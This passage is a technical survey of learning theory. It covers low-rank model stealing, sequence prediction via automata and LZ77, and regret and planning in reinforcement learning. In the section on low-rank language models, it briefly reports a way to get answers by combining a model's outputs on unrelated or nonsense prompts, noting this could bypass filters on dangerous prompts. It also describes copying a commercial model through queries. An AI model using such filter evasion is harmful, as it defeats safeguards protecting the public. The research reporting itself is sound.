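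Liu and Moitra limit the errors in two ways. They choose the basic prefixes so that no weight needs to exceed 1 in absolute value. Then, after each new symbol, they replace the forecast with the closest valid one in KL divergence. This correction never increases the relevant error, so the errors can't compound. However, the learned model must solve an optimisation problem for every symbol it generates.

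### Language models as low-rank sources

Liu and Moitra's title refers to model stealing, in which someone copies a commercial language model by sending it prompts and recording its answers. Their theorem applies if the model's probabilities have low rank, which may not be true of real language models.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found evidence for a related structure. They build a similar matrix from logits, which are essentially the logarithms of next-token probabilities. For a wide range of models, a low-rank matrix approximates this one well, and the quality of the approximation hardly changes as they add more prompts and continuations. The structure is absent at the start of training but appears early.

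As in the coin example, the model's output after one prompt is then approximately a weighted combination of its outputs after others. Golowich and colleagues used this to generate coherent answers to a prompt by sending the model only unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense, and combining the results. They point out that this could let someone get around filters that block dangerous prompts.

Even sources whose logit matrices have rank 2 can express noisy parity, so random samples aren't enough to learn this class efficiently either. In their December 2025 paper, the same three researchers therefore assume that the learner can see the next-token logits for any prompt, as some commercial services allow. They give a polynomial-time algorithm that learns any source whose logits are close enough to low rank on average. A simplified version, applied to a small model trained on children's stories,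 produced a rank-4,000 model that writes mostly readable sentences.

The theorem doesn't yet cover the language models that were measured. It requires the approximation error to fall at least as fast as 1/d^C as the rank d increases, for some large constant C. In a model with a billion parameters, the measured error falls only like 1/d^0.1. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes a rank ten billion times as large.

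### Prediction from a short window

If the goal is only to forecast well on average, a learner can ignore hidden states. It can find earlier occurrences of the last few symbols and predict whatever usually followed them. *The Power of Amnesia*, by Ron, Singer and Tishby, gives an efficient algorithm for sources where this loses nothing because the next symbol depends only on a limited number of recent symbols, which may vary with the context.

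Vatsal Sharan and colleagues proved in 2018 that a short window also works for HMMs whose hidden states depend on the distant past. Suppose a forecaster who knows the source forgets everything before some moment. All the useful information in the forgotten past is in the hidden state at that moment, and specifying one of S states takes at most log₂ S bits. The forecaster therefore loses at most log₂ S bits in total over all later predictions, compared with someone who remembers everything. Over ℓ predictions, the average loss is at most (log₂ S)/ℓ bits, so a window of (log₂ S)/ε symbols is enough to keep the average loss to ε.

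For 1,000 hidden states and an average loss of half a bit, the window has 20 symbols. With two possible symbols, there are about a million windows, so a computer can store statistics for each. For a loss of 0.1 bits, the window has 100 symbols, and there are about 10^30 windows. The data and memory needed grow exponentially with 1/ε. Sharan and colleagues also showed that, if certain random constraint problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can do much better for large alphabets.

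This method doesn't solve noisy parity, even though its average loss there is very small. Suppose a source endlessly repeats the parity construction, with 99 random bits followed by one noisy parity bit. A forecaster that treats every bit as a fair coin toss loses nothing on the random bits and about 0.53 bits on each parity bit. Its loss averages only 0.005 bits per symbol, but it fails to predict the only predictable bit in each block.

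## Efficient prediction of highly repetitive sequences

If a sequence contains no randomness, a predictor can aim for a small total number of mistakes instead of a small average loss. On some intricate sequences, the algorithms in Kosoy's three papers of March, July and September 2026 make at most a few hundred mistakes in a million symbols. The algorithms draw on stringology, the study of string algorithms, mostly for searching and compressing text. The central ideas are Kosoy's. AI models wrote most of the technical text of the first and third papers from her detailed notes, and she checked it.

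### What counts as efficient prediction

A predictor in this framework is a machine whose internal state is a string of bits. It predicts each symbol from its state alone and updates the state after seeing the true symbol, so the size of the state measures the predictor's memory.

A word complexity measure assigns a number to every finite sequence. This number may grow at most polynomially with the sequence's length, and the beginning of a sequence can't be much more complex than the whole. A predictor is efficient for a measure if it meets three conditions on every sequence of length n and complexity m:

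- It makes at most m + 1 mistakes, times a polynomial in log m and log n.
- The size of its state is at most polynomial in m and log n.
- The time for each round is at most polynomial in the size of the state.

The complexity of many interesting sequences grows only like log n. An efficient predictor then needs a state far smaller than the sequence, and its total running time grows slightly faster than n.

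If we ignore time and memory, a counting criterion settles exactly when few mistakes are possible. Let N(n, m) be the number of sequences of length n with complexity at most m. Kosoy proves that some predictor meets the first condition if and only if

log₂ N(n, m) ≤ (m + 1) · p(log m, log n)

for some polynomial p. The plurality algorithm proves one direction, and the reconstruction of sequences from lists of mistakes proves the other. In other words, about m bits, up to logarithmic factors, must be enough to single out a sequence of complexity m.

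The number of states passes this test for deterministic automata but not for nondeterministic ones. For any grid of 1,024 by 1,024 bits, written out row by row, a nondeterministic automaton with about 3,000 states can compute each bit from its position in binary. It reads the row number, branches to every column that contains a 1 in that row, and accepts if the column number matches one of them. Because the million bits are arbitrary, an adversary can choose them to make every prediction wrong. On such grids, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of states.

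### Automata that read the position

The simplest of the measures is automaticity, the number of states in the smallest automaton that can compute every symbol of the sequence from its position, written in some base k with leading zeros. In the first version, the automaton reads the most significant digit first. An infinite sequence is called automatic if a single automaton computes the symbol at every position. The Thue–Morse sequence is automatic, with automaticity two in base 2.

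Sequences with low automaticity are predictable because they contain few different blocks. For each power of k, we can divide the sequence into consecutive blocks of that length. The first base-k digits of a position determine its block, and the remaining digits determine its place within the block. If the first digits of two blocks lead the automaton to the same state, the same remaining digits give the same output, so the blocks are equal. An automaton with m states therefore produces at most m different complete blocks of each length. The Thue–Morse sequence has two of each: 01 and 10 at length 2, 0110 and 1001 at length 4, and so on.

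Kosoy's hierarchical dictionary plurality (HDP) algorithm stores each distinct block once, as a list of references to shorter blocks. Among the stored blocks that fit what it has seen of the current block, those of the greatest length vote on the next symbol.

After the first eight Thue–Morse symbols, 01101001, the only stored block of length eight is the sequence so far. HDP therefore predicts that this block will repeat, starting with 0, but the next symbol is 1. Among the stored blocks of length four, only 1001 begins with 1, so HDP predicts the next three symbols correctly. If ties go to 0, HDP is wrong only at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on (counting from 0), where the sequence starts to repeat everything so far with 0s and 1s swapped. HDP therefore makes 20 mistakes in the first million symbols, while the general bound for two states and base 2 is about 3,350.

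The drawback of automaticity is that it depends on the base. Suppose a sequence has 1,024 a's, then 1,024 b's, and repeats this pattern 1,024 times. In base 2, a single digit of the position determines the symbol, and an automaton with 13 states is enough. In base 3, the automaton needs at least 728 states. A predictor for real data has no obvious reason to prefer one base to another.

### Straight-line programs and LZ77

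A straight-line program is a list of rules that build one sequence out of named pieces, without using a base. Each rule defines a piece as a series of symbols and other pieces, and no piece may contain itself, even indirectly. The size of the program is the total length of its rules. For example, the rules "P = abra" and "S = P c a d P" have a total size of 9 and produce "abracadabra", which is 11 symbols long.

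A straight-line program can be exponentially smaller than the sequence it produces. For the Thue–Morse sequence, let A be 0 and B be 1, then repeatedly replace A with AB and B with BA. Each step doubles the length and adds only four to the program's size, so a program of size 78 produces 1,048,576 symbols. The same construction works for any automaton that reads the most significant digit first, with one string for each state and block length. A sequence with low automaticity in any base therefore has a small straight-line program.

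Kosoy's prediction algorithm uses a closely related measure from data compression, the number of factors that LZ77 produces. LZ77, by Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv, cuts a sequence into factors from left to right. Each factor is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of a string that starts earlier in the sequence. A copy may overlap its source, so "abababab" has only three factors: a, b and ababab. The number of factors is never greater than the size of the smallest straight-line program, and that size is at most about log n times the number of factors.

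The Lempel–Ziv plurality (LZP) algorithm predicts the next symbol from the factor in progress. Each earlier occurrence of this partial factor votes for the symbol that followed it, and LZP predicts the symbol with the most votes. When the true symbol appears, LZP discards the occurrences that voted for a different one. If any occurrences remain, the symbol extends the factor. Otherwise, the symbol begins a new factor, and its own earlier occurrences vote next.

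The Fibonacci word shows how this works. Its construction starts with 0 and 01, and each later word joins the two before it, with the longer one first: 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. LZ77 cuts the infinite word that results into

0 | 1 | 0 | 010 | 10010 | 01010010 | …

When the sixth factor begins with 0, there are seven earlier 0s. Four of them vote for 1 and three for 0, so LZP correctly predicts 1, and four voters remain. All four then vote for 0, which is correct. Next, three vote for 0 and one for 1, but the true symbol is 1, so LZP makes a mistake and only one voter remains. That voter correctly predicts the factor's remaining four symbols but is wrong about the next symbol, which begins a new factor.

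The mistake bound follows from the way voters drop out. Suppose a sequence has n symbols and m factors. LZP makes at most one mistake on the first symbol of each factor. After that symbol, there are fewer than n voters. As in the plurality algorithm, each mistake within the factor removes at least half of them. But a factor longer than one symbol is a copy of an earlier passage, and the voter at the start of that passage stays correct until the factor ends. At least one voter therefore always remains, and the number of voters can halve at most log₂ n times. Each factor costs at most 1 + log₂ n mistakes, so the total is at most

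m(1 + log₂ n).

The factors of the Fibonacci word have lengths 1, 1, 1, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on, which are consecutive Fibonacci numbers from 3 onwards. The first million symbols contain 29 factors, and log₂ of a million is about 19.9, so LZP makes at most 607 mistakes on them. The true number is probably much lower. On the first 32 symbols, the bound is 42, but LZP makes eight mistakes if it predicts 0 whenever there is a tie or no voter.

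LZP stores the list of factors instead of the whole sequence. For a million symbols of the Fibonacci word, the list takes roughly 1,200 bits. LZP counts the votes with a compressed index that Dominik Kempa and Tomasz Kociumaka published in 2023, so it never unpacks the sequence. The time bound for each round is proportional to m(log n)⁷. For a million symbols, (log n)⁷ is more than a billion, so storing the whole sequence would be simpler at this length.

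Many morphic sequences, which come from repeatedly replacing each symbol with a fixed word, also have few factors. For example, the rules "0 becomes 01" and "1 becomes 0" produce the Fibonacci word. When this process generates a sequence directly, the number of factors stays bounded, grows like log n, or grows at most like the square root of n. Kosoy also covers characteristic words, which record how a straight line crosses a grid. For every slope, the smallest straight-line program has size at most 24 log₂ n + 8.

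As far as Kosoy knows, nobody had used LZ77 for prediction before LZP. Earlier compression-based predictors used LZ78, a later method by the same inventors. LZ78 can't compress n symbols to fewer than about √n, even if they are all equal. The best-known LZ78 predictor, from 1992, has a regret bound proportional to n/√(log n), compared with (log n)² mistakes for LZP on automatic sequences.

### Starting with the last digit

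Some simple patterns consist of interleaved sequences rather than repeated passages. One example is the string formed by writing all the 16-bit numbers in order, from 0000000000000000 to 1111111111111111. The last bits of successive numbers are 01010101..., the second-to-last bits are 00110011..., and so on, so the string interleaves 16 periodic sequences.

An automaton that reads the position from the least significant digit needs only 33 states for this list. The last four digits of the position determine which bit of a number to report, and the other 16 digits are the number itself. The automaton reads the four digits first, counts to the right bit and reports it. An automaton that starts with the most significant digit has to store all 16 bits of the number until it reads the last four digits, so it needs at least 65,536 states. LZ77 doesn't exploit the pattern well either. A sequence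 with m factors contains at most 16m different strings of length 16, and this list contains all 65,536 such strings, so the list has at least 4,096 factors.

*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm, called tabular plurality, for this version of automaticity. The algorithm compares evenly spaced subsequences, such as the symbols at positions 3, 11, 19 and so on, which all leave remainder 3 when divided by 8. If the digits of two remainders lead the automaton to the same state, their subsequences are equal. For each power of the base, the algorithm therefore groups the remainders whose subsequences haven't yet differed, and there are never more groups than states.

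When the algorithm can't yet tell which group a remainder belongs to, it picks the group that fits the evidence and to which it has already assigned the most comparable remainders. It then copies the corresponding symbol from that group's subsequence. For the list of 16-bit numbers, the explicit bound in the proof gives at most about 24,600 mistakes in 1,048,576 symbols, or 2.3%.

### Arithmetic repetition complexity

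The next measure, arithmetic repetition complexity, covers both copied passages and interleaved patterns. An arithmetic repetition system describes a sequence by a set of statements. Each statement either gives the symbol at one position or requires the symbols at one series of evenly spaced positions to equal those at another. Together, the statements must determine every symbol, either directly or by copying it from an earlier position. The arithmetic repetition complexity of a sequence is the number of statements in the smallest system that describes it.

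In the list of 16-bit numbers, five statements determine all the second-to-last bits:

- Position 14 holds 0.
- Position 30 copies position 14.
- Position 46 holds 1.
- Position 62 copies position 46.
- Positions 78, 94, 110 and so on copy positions 14, 30, 46 and so on.

No other column needs more than five, so the complexity of the whole list is at most 80.

An LZ77 factor is either a single symbol or a copy of consecutive positions, so this complexity is at most the number of factors. Kosoy also proves that it is at most about k · log_k n times the automaticity in base k with the least significant digit first. It also grows slowly for mix-automatic sequences, which come from automata that may use different bases in different states.

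The predictor for this measure adapts an algorithm by Nirmit Joshi and colleagues. It considers all copying rules at once. Each rule restricts only the symbols it would copy and allows anything elsewhere. Every rule starts with weight 1. For each symbol, the predictor adds up the weights of the rules that allow it, then predicts the symbol with the largest total. When the true symbol appears, the predictor deletes the rules that forbade that symbol and doubles the weight of each remaining rule that forbade the prediction.

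The predicted symbol had at least as much support as the true one, so deleting the wrong rules removes at least as much weight as doubling the rules that predicted the true symbol adds. The total weight therefore never exceeds its starting value of H, the initial number of rules. A correct rule is never deleted, and its weight doubles each time the predictor contradicts it. Its weight can't exceed H, so this happens at most log₂ H times.

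Suppose the sequence has a description with m statements. Each mistake either falls on a symbol that a statement gives directly or contradicts a correct copying rule in the description. Specifying a rule takes a few whole numbers no greater than n, so log₂ H is proportional to log n. The total number of mistakes is therefore at most proportional to m log n. Kosoy's version adds new rules as the sequence grows, so the predictor needn't know n in advance.

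The predictor runs in polynomial time, but its memory bound is polynomial in n and doesn't shrink for simple sequences. The number of possible copying rules grows roughly as n⁴, so a direct implementation would have to track about 10²³ rules for a million symbols. Kosoy doesn't know whether a predictor for this measure can also meet the memory condition.

### Layered ziplines

Zipline programs resemble straight-line programs but interleave pieces instead of joining them end to end. For example, interleaving 000 and 111 gives 010101. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time predictor can make few mistakes on all sequences with small zipline programs. *Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, 2026) recovers a good memory bound by restricting these programs.

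A layered zipline program arranges its pieces in layers. All the pieces in a layer interleave the same number of sequences, and this number must come from a fixed list, such as 2 and 3. The width of a program is the number of pieces in its largest layer, and the complexity of a sequence is the smallest width of any layered program that produces it. Finding a symbol in such a program is like converting a number of seconds into seconds, minutes, hours and days by dividing by 60, then by 60 again, then by 24. The predictor is given the list of possible divisors, but not the order in which they occur.

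Kosoy's algorithm P³ keeps tables like those of tabular plurality for many products of the allowed divisors. Each order of divisors gives a forecast, and P³ takes a weighted vote among them. With the divisors 2 and 3, it simultaneously covers the bases 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and so on, although the bound weakens as the base grows.

P³ is efficient in mistakes, time and memory, but the programs it covers can't copy arbitrary passages as LZ77 does or use divisors outside the list of allowed ones. A longer list makes the measure more flexible but weakens the memory bound, which includes a factor of roughly (log n)^c for c allowed divisors. For a million symbols and the divisors 2 and 3, this factor is about 500. For the first ten primes, it is about 10^14, so the bound is much larger than the sequence.

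The table gives the bounds for a fixed alphabet, up to constant factors, where m is the complexity under each row's measure. The bound in the last row also assumes a fixed list of divisors.

| Measure | Mistakes | Memory in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Automaticity in base k, most significant digit first | km · log(m + 1) · (log n)² | km · log(m + 1) · log n |
| Number of LZ77 factors | m · log n | m · log n |
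| Automaticity in base k, least significant digit first | km · log(km) · log n | m · (k · log m · log n + (log n)²) |
| Arithmetic repetition complexity | m · log n | polynomial in n |
| Width of a layered zipline program with c allowed divisors | m · log(m + 1) · (log n)² | m · (log n)^(c + 1) |

Kosoy leaves open whether this trade-off between reach and efficiency is necessary or only a limitation of her methods. She also asks whether the memory bound has to grow exponentially with the number of divisors.

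### Why cryptography does not rule this out

Kearns and Valiant proved that if RSA is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn all small automata from random examples. Their proof needs a distribution that produces only long strings encoding encrypted messages. Kosoy's algorithms can still predict the outputs of small automata because the inputs are successive positions in a sequence (0, 1, 2 and so on), so nobody can choose harder ones.

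When the predictor reaches a position, it has seen the symbols at all earlier positions, so it can compare how the automaton responds to the same digits after different beginnings, much as L* does with membership queries. But it can't skip ahead. It would have to process at least 2^999 symbols to reach a position with 1,000 binary digits, so its success doesn't help anyone decrypt a message of that length. As Kosoy points out, Sara Porat and Jerome Feldman studied an equivalent problem in 1991. Their algorithm learns an automaton from strings in a fixed order and finds the smallest one, but they gave no explicit mistake bound.

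The output of a secure pseudorandom generator must have high complexity under all five measures, because otherwise Kosoy's algorithms would predict it. Solomonoff induction treats the same output as simple because a short program generates it. Kosoy's measures are feasible substitutes for program length partly because they assign high complexity to such sequences.

### Noise, text and the plan for agents

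All these guarantees are for deterministic sequences, and even moderate noise can make them useless. Suppose we flip each symbol of the Thue–Morse sequence with probability 10%. Someone who knew the rule would make about 100,000 mistakes in a million symbols. The noise adds about 0.47 bits of randomness per symbol. By a standard estimate, this produces about 23,500 LZ77 factors, which makes LZP's bound about 490,000 mistakes, hardly better than random guessing.

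The bound is of little use for ordinary text for a similar reason. For a million characters, it is below one million only if the average factor is longer than about 21 characters, and ordinary prose repeats in much shorter pieces. The papers include no experiments on real data. When a reader asked how LZP would do on text, Kosoy replied that she hadn't tried it, but that the text's size after LZ77 compression would give a good idea. She expects any reasonable text predictor to need a theory of random processes, and calls the deterministic setting a toy model.

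She plans to extend the results to random processes, and then to agents that act in an environment and seek rewards. She says she has some concrete leads and sees no barrier in principle, but the three papers do not prove these extensions. She also plans to develop more powerful compositional languages. Another of her hypotheses is that complexity measures of this kind could explain how well deep learning generalises, and researchers could test this by experiment.

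## Acting in environments that behave like automata

An agent has to choose actions, which affect both its rewards and what it observes, so it faces difficulties that a predictor doesn't. It may need to find one rewarding sequence of actions among trillions, and a single bad action may permanently prevent it from getting high rewards. Even with a correct model of its environment, the agent may be unable to compute a good plan.

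### Regret in Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) has S states and A actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a random reward between 0 and 1, whose average depends only on s and a, and moves to state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The agent sees which state it is in but has to learn the probabilities and rewards.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define regret without discounting. Let ρ\* be the highest long-run average reward that any policy can achieve. After T steps with rewards r₁ to r_T, the regret is

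Tρ\* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T).

An agent learns successfully if this total grows more slowly than T, because its average loss per step then goes to zero.

The bounds depend on the diameter D of the MDP. The fastest policy for getting from one state to another takes some average number of steps, and D is the largest such average over all pairs of states. D matters because an agent that tries a bad action may need up to D steps on average to get back to where it was doing well.

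The algorithm that Jaksch and colleagues propose, UCRL2, relies on optimism. It considers every MDP that is statistically plausible given the data so far, picks the one that promises the highest average reward, and follows the best policy for it. If the promise is true, the agent does well. If it is false, the agent collects the very data that correct the mistake. UCRL2 computes a new policy only when it has doubled the number of times it has tried some action in some state. With probability at least 1 − δ, its regret is at most

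34 · D · S · √(A · T · ln(T/δ)).

For 100 states, two actions and a diameter of 10, this bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.05, with 99% confidence, after about 70 trillion steps. The number of steps actually needed may be far lower. Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015 · √(DSAT) on some MDP, if S and A are at least 10 and D and T are large enough. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this lower bound is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of √(DS). A version of UCRL2 that restarts on a fixed schedule can handle an MDP that changes a limited number of times, but its regret then grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T.

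Both bounds grow with the number of states, so they are too large to be useful for an environment with many parts. Take 20 objects that can each be in ten conditions (10^20 states), with ten actions and a diameter of 400. The lower bound implies that for any algorithm, there is some environment of this size in which it will still have lost an average of at least 0.015 per step after 4 × 10^23 steps. At a billion steps per second, that many steps would take about 13 million years. The environments used to prove this bound have no structure that an agent could exploit, whereas a room full of objects usually has a lot.

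### Planning with a correct model

A factored MDP describes a world object by object. Suppose a world has 20 objects, each in one of ten conditions, and each object's next condition depends on the agent's action and the current conditions of three objects. With ten actions, the factored MDP needs 20 × 10 × 1,000 = 200,000 probability distributions, while a table of all the states needs 10^21. Michael Kearns and Daphne Koller showed in 1999 that an agent can learn a factored MDP from an amount of data polynomial in the size of this description. Their agent must be given in advance which objects influence which, and it needs a planning subroutine.

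No efficient subroutine can plan well in every factored MDP. The problem is already PSPACE-complete when the model is a list of small automata that must all accept the agent's actions. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that with random transitions and plans of unlimited length, deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXPTIME-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it, even if P equals NP. If plans are limited to polynomially many steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

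In a partially observed MDP (POMDP), the agent receives only signals that depend on the hidden state, so the best action may depend on the whole history of actions and signals. This makes planning hard even with few states. With two actions and two signals, there are about 10^18 possible histories of 30 steps. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning for a limited number of steps in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon later showed that without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve the problem in general, however long it runs.

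*Polynomial Time Reinforcement Learning in Factored State MDPs with Linear Value Functions* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for learning and planning in factored MDPs, without assuming that a planning subroutine is supplied. The algorithm requires the long-run value of a state to be a weighted sum of terms that each involve only a few objects. For example, with 20 objects that each have 10 possible states, 200 numbers would describe the value of all 10^20 states if each term involved one object. The condition fails when value depends on a combination of many objects, such as when 20 switches must all be in the right position.

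### The password environment

The automaton that accepts a single password becomes an environment if the agent has to type the password itself. In Kosoy's version, from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, the agent enters n bits one at a time and always sees what it has typed so far. If the bits match the password, it reaches a state where it can stay indefinitely; otherwise, it has to start again. That state gives a reward of 1 per step, and all other states give none. The agent can get from any state to any other in at most 2n steps, so no action is irreversible.

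This environment has a short description, because it takes only n bits to specify the password and a fixed number to specify the rules. If K is the description length, we might hope for a regret bound proportional to

K^a · D^b · T^c,

where a, b and c are constants and c is below 1. Kosoy notes that Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved a bound of this kind for bandits, in which regret grows with the square root of the amount of information to be learned.

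The password example shows that no such bound is possible for MDPs. In T = n · 2^(n−1) steps, the agent can try at most half of the passwords. If the password is random, there is at least a 50% chance that the agent has earned nothing by then, while an agent that knew the password would have earned almost 1 per step, so the expected regret is roughly T/2 or more. K and D grow only in proportion to n, but T grows exponentially, so for large enough n the regret exceeds any bound of the form above.

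For a 40-bit password, T is about 2.2 × 10^13 steps, and the regret is about 1.1 × 10^13. If the description length K is 100 bits and the diameter D is 80, K · D · √T is about 3.8 × 10^10, about 300 times too small to bound the regret.

The theorem of Jaksch and colleagues still holds, because each string the agent might have typed counts as a separate state, and there are 2^40 of these. Hiding the screen would reduce the environment to 80 states, one with the reward and the rest recording how many bits have been typed and whether all of them were correct. But the agent couldn't see which state it was in, so it would face a POMDP and still have to guess.

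Kosoy considers this a defect in the definition of regret, not in the agent, since no agent could do better without being told the password. She has proposed splitting the shortest description of an environment into a program for the general rules and a string for the random details. Regret would then compare the agent with one that knows the rules but not the details. Under this definition, an agent would incur no regret for failing to guess a random password.

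She has also looked for bounds that depend on the hypothesis class instead of the number of states. In *Entropic Regret I*, she objects that the usual bounds cover every possible table of transitions, while an intelligent agent should expect patterns and prefer simple hypotheses. In response, she derives a regret bound for deterministic MDPs without irreversible actions. The bound in *Dimensional regret without resets* uses several measures of dimension. One is the number of linearly independent distributions over next states that the hypotheses allow for each state and action. With only two hypotheses, this number is at most two, however many states there are.

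### Exploration compared with prediction

The password is hard to find because there is too little data. Exploration can also be computationally hard even when data are plentiful. A robot's camera may never record the same image twice, although only a few facts about its surroundings matter. A block MDP represents this situation as a small hidden MDP whose states produce random images. Each image can come from only one hidden state, unlike in a POMDP, so some rule, called a decoder, recovers the state from the image. The agent knows only that the decoder belongs to a class Φ.

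*Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents an algorithm that alternates between learning to distinguish states and using what it has learned to reach new ones. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the number of hidden states and the length of an episode, and doesn't depend on the number of possible images, which can be infinite. But without further assumptions, the computing time of the known methods grows with the number of decoders. If the decoders are neural networks, that number is exponential in the number of neurons.

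Much of this difficulty could come from learning to predict, which is hard in theory but often easy in practice. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, therefore ask whether exploration adds its own difficulty. In their prediction task, the learner receives images with yes-or-no labels, where the probability of a "yes" depends only on the hidden state, and must estimate this probability for new images. In the exploration task, the agent receives no labels or rewards and must find policies that together reach every reachable hidden state.

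They prove that exploration can be harder by any polynomial factor. Let H be the length of an episode. For every constant C, they construct a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes at least

(H · A · S · log |Φ|)^C

times as long as prediction. The proof rests on parity with noise. If the labels are wrong with probability 1/2 − δ, it assumes that the time needed to learn the parity rule grows faster than any polynomial in 1/δ. In the construction, an algorithm that solves parity problems with relatively little noise is enough for prediction, but an efficient explorer could be used to solve problems with much more noise.

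The prediction task covers only collections of images that some policy in the family of environments could produce. Golowich and colleagues consider this fair, since an agent's own data normally have this form. They also show that, under another cryptographic assumption, an agent that seeks rewards can't always learn efficiently, even with a perfect solver for the prediction task. In some special cases, such as block MDPs with deterministic transitions, good prediction makes learning to act easy.

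These results matter for Kosoy's suggestion that neural networks may already learn the prior she is looking for. The evidence for this comes largely from the networks' success at prediction. Even if she is right, an agent with the same prior might be unable to explore efficiently.

### Irreversible actions

All the regret bounds so far assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Suppose it must choose between two doors that lock behind it. One leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the other to a reward of 0. If the agent doesn't know which is which, it will choose the wrong door with probability at least one half in one of the two possible environments. Its average regret there will never fall below one half. Real environments contain many such choices, and Kosoy points out that other agents create more, because they remember how they have been treated.

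A Bayes-optimal policy still exists, but Kosoy notes that approximating it is NP-hard, even when the prior contains only a few deterministic MDPs with few states.

Such small hypotheses can still create a hard planning problem. One example uses a list of logical clauses, such as "x₁ is true, x₂ is false or x₅ is true", and the agent sets each variable in turn. The prior contains one hypothesis for each clause, all equally likely. Under each hypothesis, the agent moves to a permanent state with reward 1 as soon as a choice makes the corresponding clause true. If it sets all the variables without making that clause true, it moves to a permanent state with reward 0. Until then, it sees only which variable comes next.

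Each hypothesis is a deterministic MDP with just two more states than there are variables, and the best action is obvious to an agent that knows which hypothesis is true. An agent that doesn't know has to find the choices that make as many clauses true as possible, which is NP-hard. If the agent could start again after a failure, it could try other choices until it found the reward, and the earlier failures would have a negligible effect in the long run.

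Kosoy suggests looking for algorithms that come within a guaranteed factor of the best Bayesian plan. In the environments built from formulas, random choices make seven eighths of the clauses true on average if every clause contains three different variables. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a larger constant fraction, even when some set of choices makes all the clauses true. Kosoy leaves open whether exact Bayesian planning is harder than the problems in NP.

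Another approach is to give the agent information about what is safe. In Kosoy's proposal for an expanding safety envelope, the agent starts with some actions that it knows to be safe. By exploring these, it may discover other safe actions, which it can then explore in turn. Its regret is measured against the best policy that uses only actions it could discover in this way. In her earlier work on delegation, the agent can hand control to an advisor. She proved regret bounds for finite MDPs in which the advisor avoids catastrophic actions and has some chance of choosing a nearly optimal one. Both approaches rely on an outside source for some of the knowledge that the agent would otherwise have to learn.

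### Environments with a hidden automaton

In a regular decision process, the current observation doesn't contain everything the agent needs, but a finite automaton that reads the history can supply the rest. Suppose a switch unlocks a distant door when the agent presses it and locks the door again at the next press. The agent can't see the lock, but it can work out the lock's state by remembering whether it has pressed the switch an odd or even number of times. An agent in an ordinary MDP sees the state it needs, but here it has to construct one, as Cipollone explains in a doctoral thesis on the subject.

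An agent can use methods for learning probabilistic deterministic finite automata (PDFAs) to reconstruct the hidden automaton in its environment. While the agent follows a fixed exploration policy, its actions, observations and rewards form a random sequence, and the automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the latest step. The agent can therefore group histories that lead to similar futures, as Clark and Thollard's algorithm does with strings. Once it has reconstructed the automaton, it adds the automaton's state to each observation. The result is an ordinary MDP, in which it can plan in polynomial time.

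Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo proved that an agent can find a nearly optimal policy this way in time polynomial in several parameters of the process, including how easily exploration reaches the automaton's states and how clearly those states differ in what follows them. The password environment with a hidden screen shows why such parameters are necessary. It is a regular decision process with only 80 states, but after one bit, a right and a wrong start differ only in the probability that random typing then leads to the reward, which is 2^(−39) for the right start and zero for the wrong one.

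In 2023, Roberto Cipollone, Ronca and colleagues gave a version for agents that learn from existing records and can't explore. In 2024, Ahana Deb, Cipollone, Ronca and colleagues followed it with a method that compares states by the probabilities of sets of futures instead of single futures. This method avoids the old measure of distinguishability and needs less data in environments that simple formal languages can describe.

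Ronca and colleagues point out that the complexity of existing automata-learning algorithms depends directly on the number of automaton states, which can grow very fast in such applications. Learning cascades would need less data, but there is still no efficient algorithm for it.

### Informative observations

Another condition, observability, helps with POMDPs whose transitions may be random. The same three researchers who separated exploration from prediction studied it in 2022. A POMDP is observable if substantially different beliefs about the hidden state lead to substantially different expectations about the next signal. For example, a sensor that reports which of two states the agent is in and is right 80% of the time meets the condition. An agent certain of the first state gives an 80% probability to the sensor reporting that state, while an agent certain of the second gives the same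 report 20%.

New signals then correct old errors, so an agent can plan using only a short window of recent actions and signals. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi used this to design algorithms for planning and, in a second paper, for learning. Both run in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the exponent grows slowly with the size of the problem instead of staying fixed. They also proved that planning in these POMDPs can't be much faster in the worst case, under a common assumption about the difficulty of logical problems. The hidden password fails the condition completely, because right and wrong bits produce the same signals until the last bit.

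### Building environments from parts

Kosoy's compositional polytope-MDPs restrict how the parts of an environment fit together. The language for describing these environments has two operations, one of which combines parts that don't interact. A room with 20 independent objects, each with ten states, can then be described by 20 small models with 200 states in total.

The other operation combines fast and slow processes. Suppose a robot moves between rooms every few minutes, and a house falls into disrepair over several months. The house's condition depends only on how the robot divides its time between cleaning, repairs and charging. The possible divisions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides like a cube or a pyramid. Each point in this shape can serve as an action in the slow process, so a model of that process doesn't need to include the robot's individual movements. Kosoy also sees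 this as a natural way to define instrumental values, since the robot may value time spent on repairs for its effect on the house.

Planning is efficient in this language, unlike in general factored MDPs, but only because the language is narrow. It leaves out the effects that objects in a real room have on one another, and Kosoy wants to add further operations. She plans to prove the missing regret bounds first for algorithms with unlimited computing time, then for efficient ones.

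A related framework, published at NeurIPS in 2020, has proofs about both learning and planning. It divides an MDP into smaller ones and assumes that some of these are exact copies of each other. An agent in a building with 50 identical rooms could then learn how one room works and apply that to the rest. The gains depend on this repetition, which a polytope-MDP doesn't need.

### Worlds outside the hypothesis class

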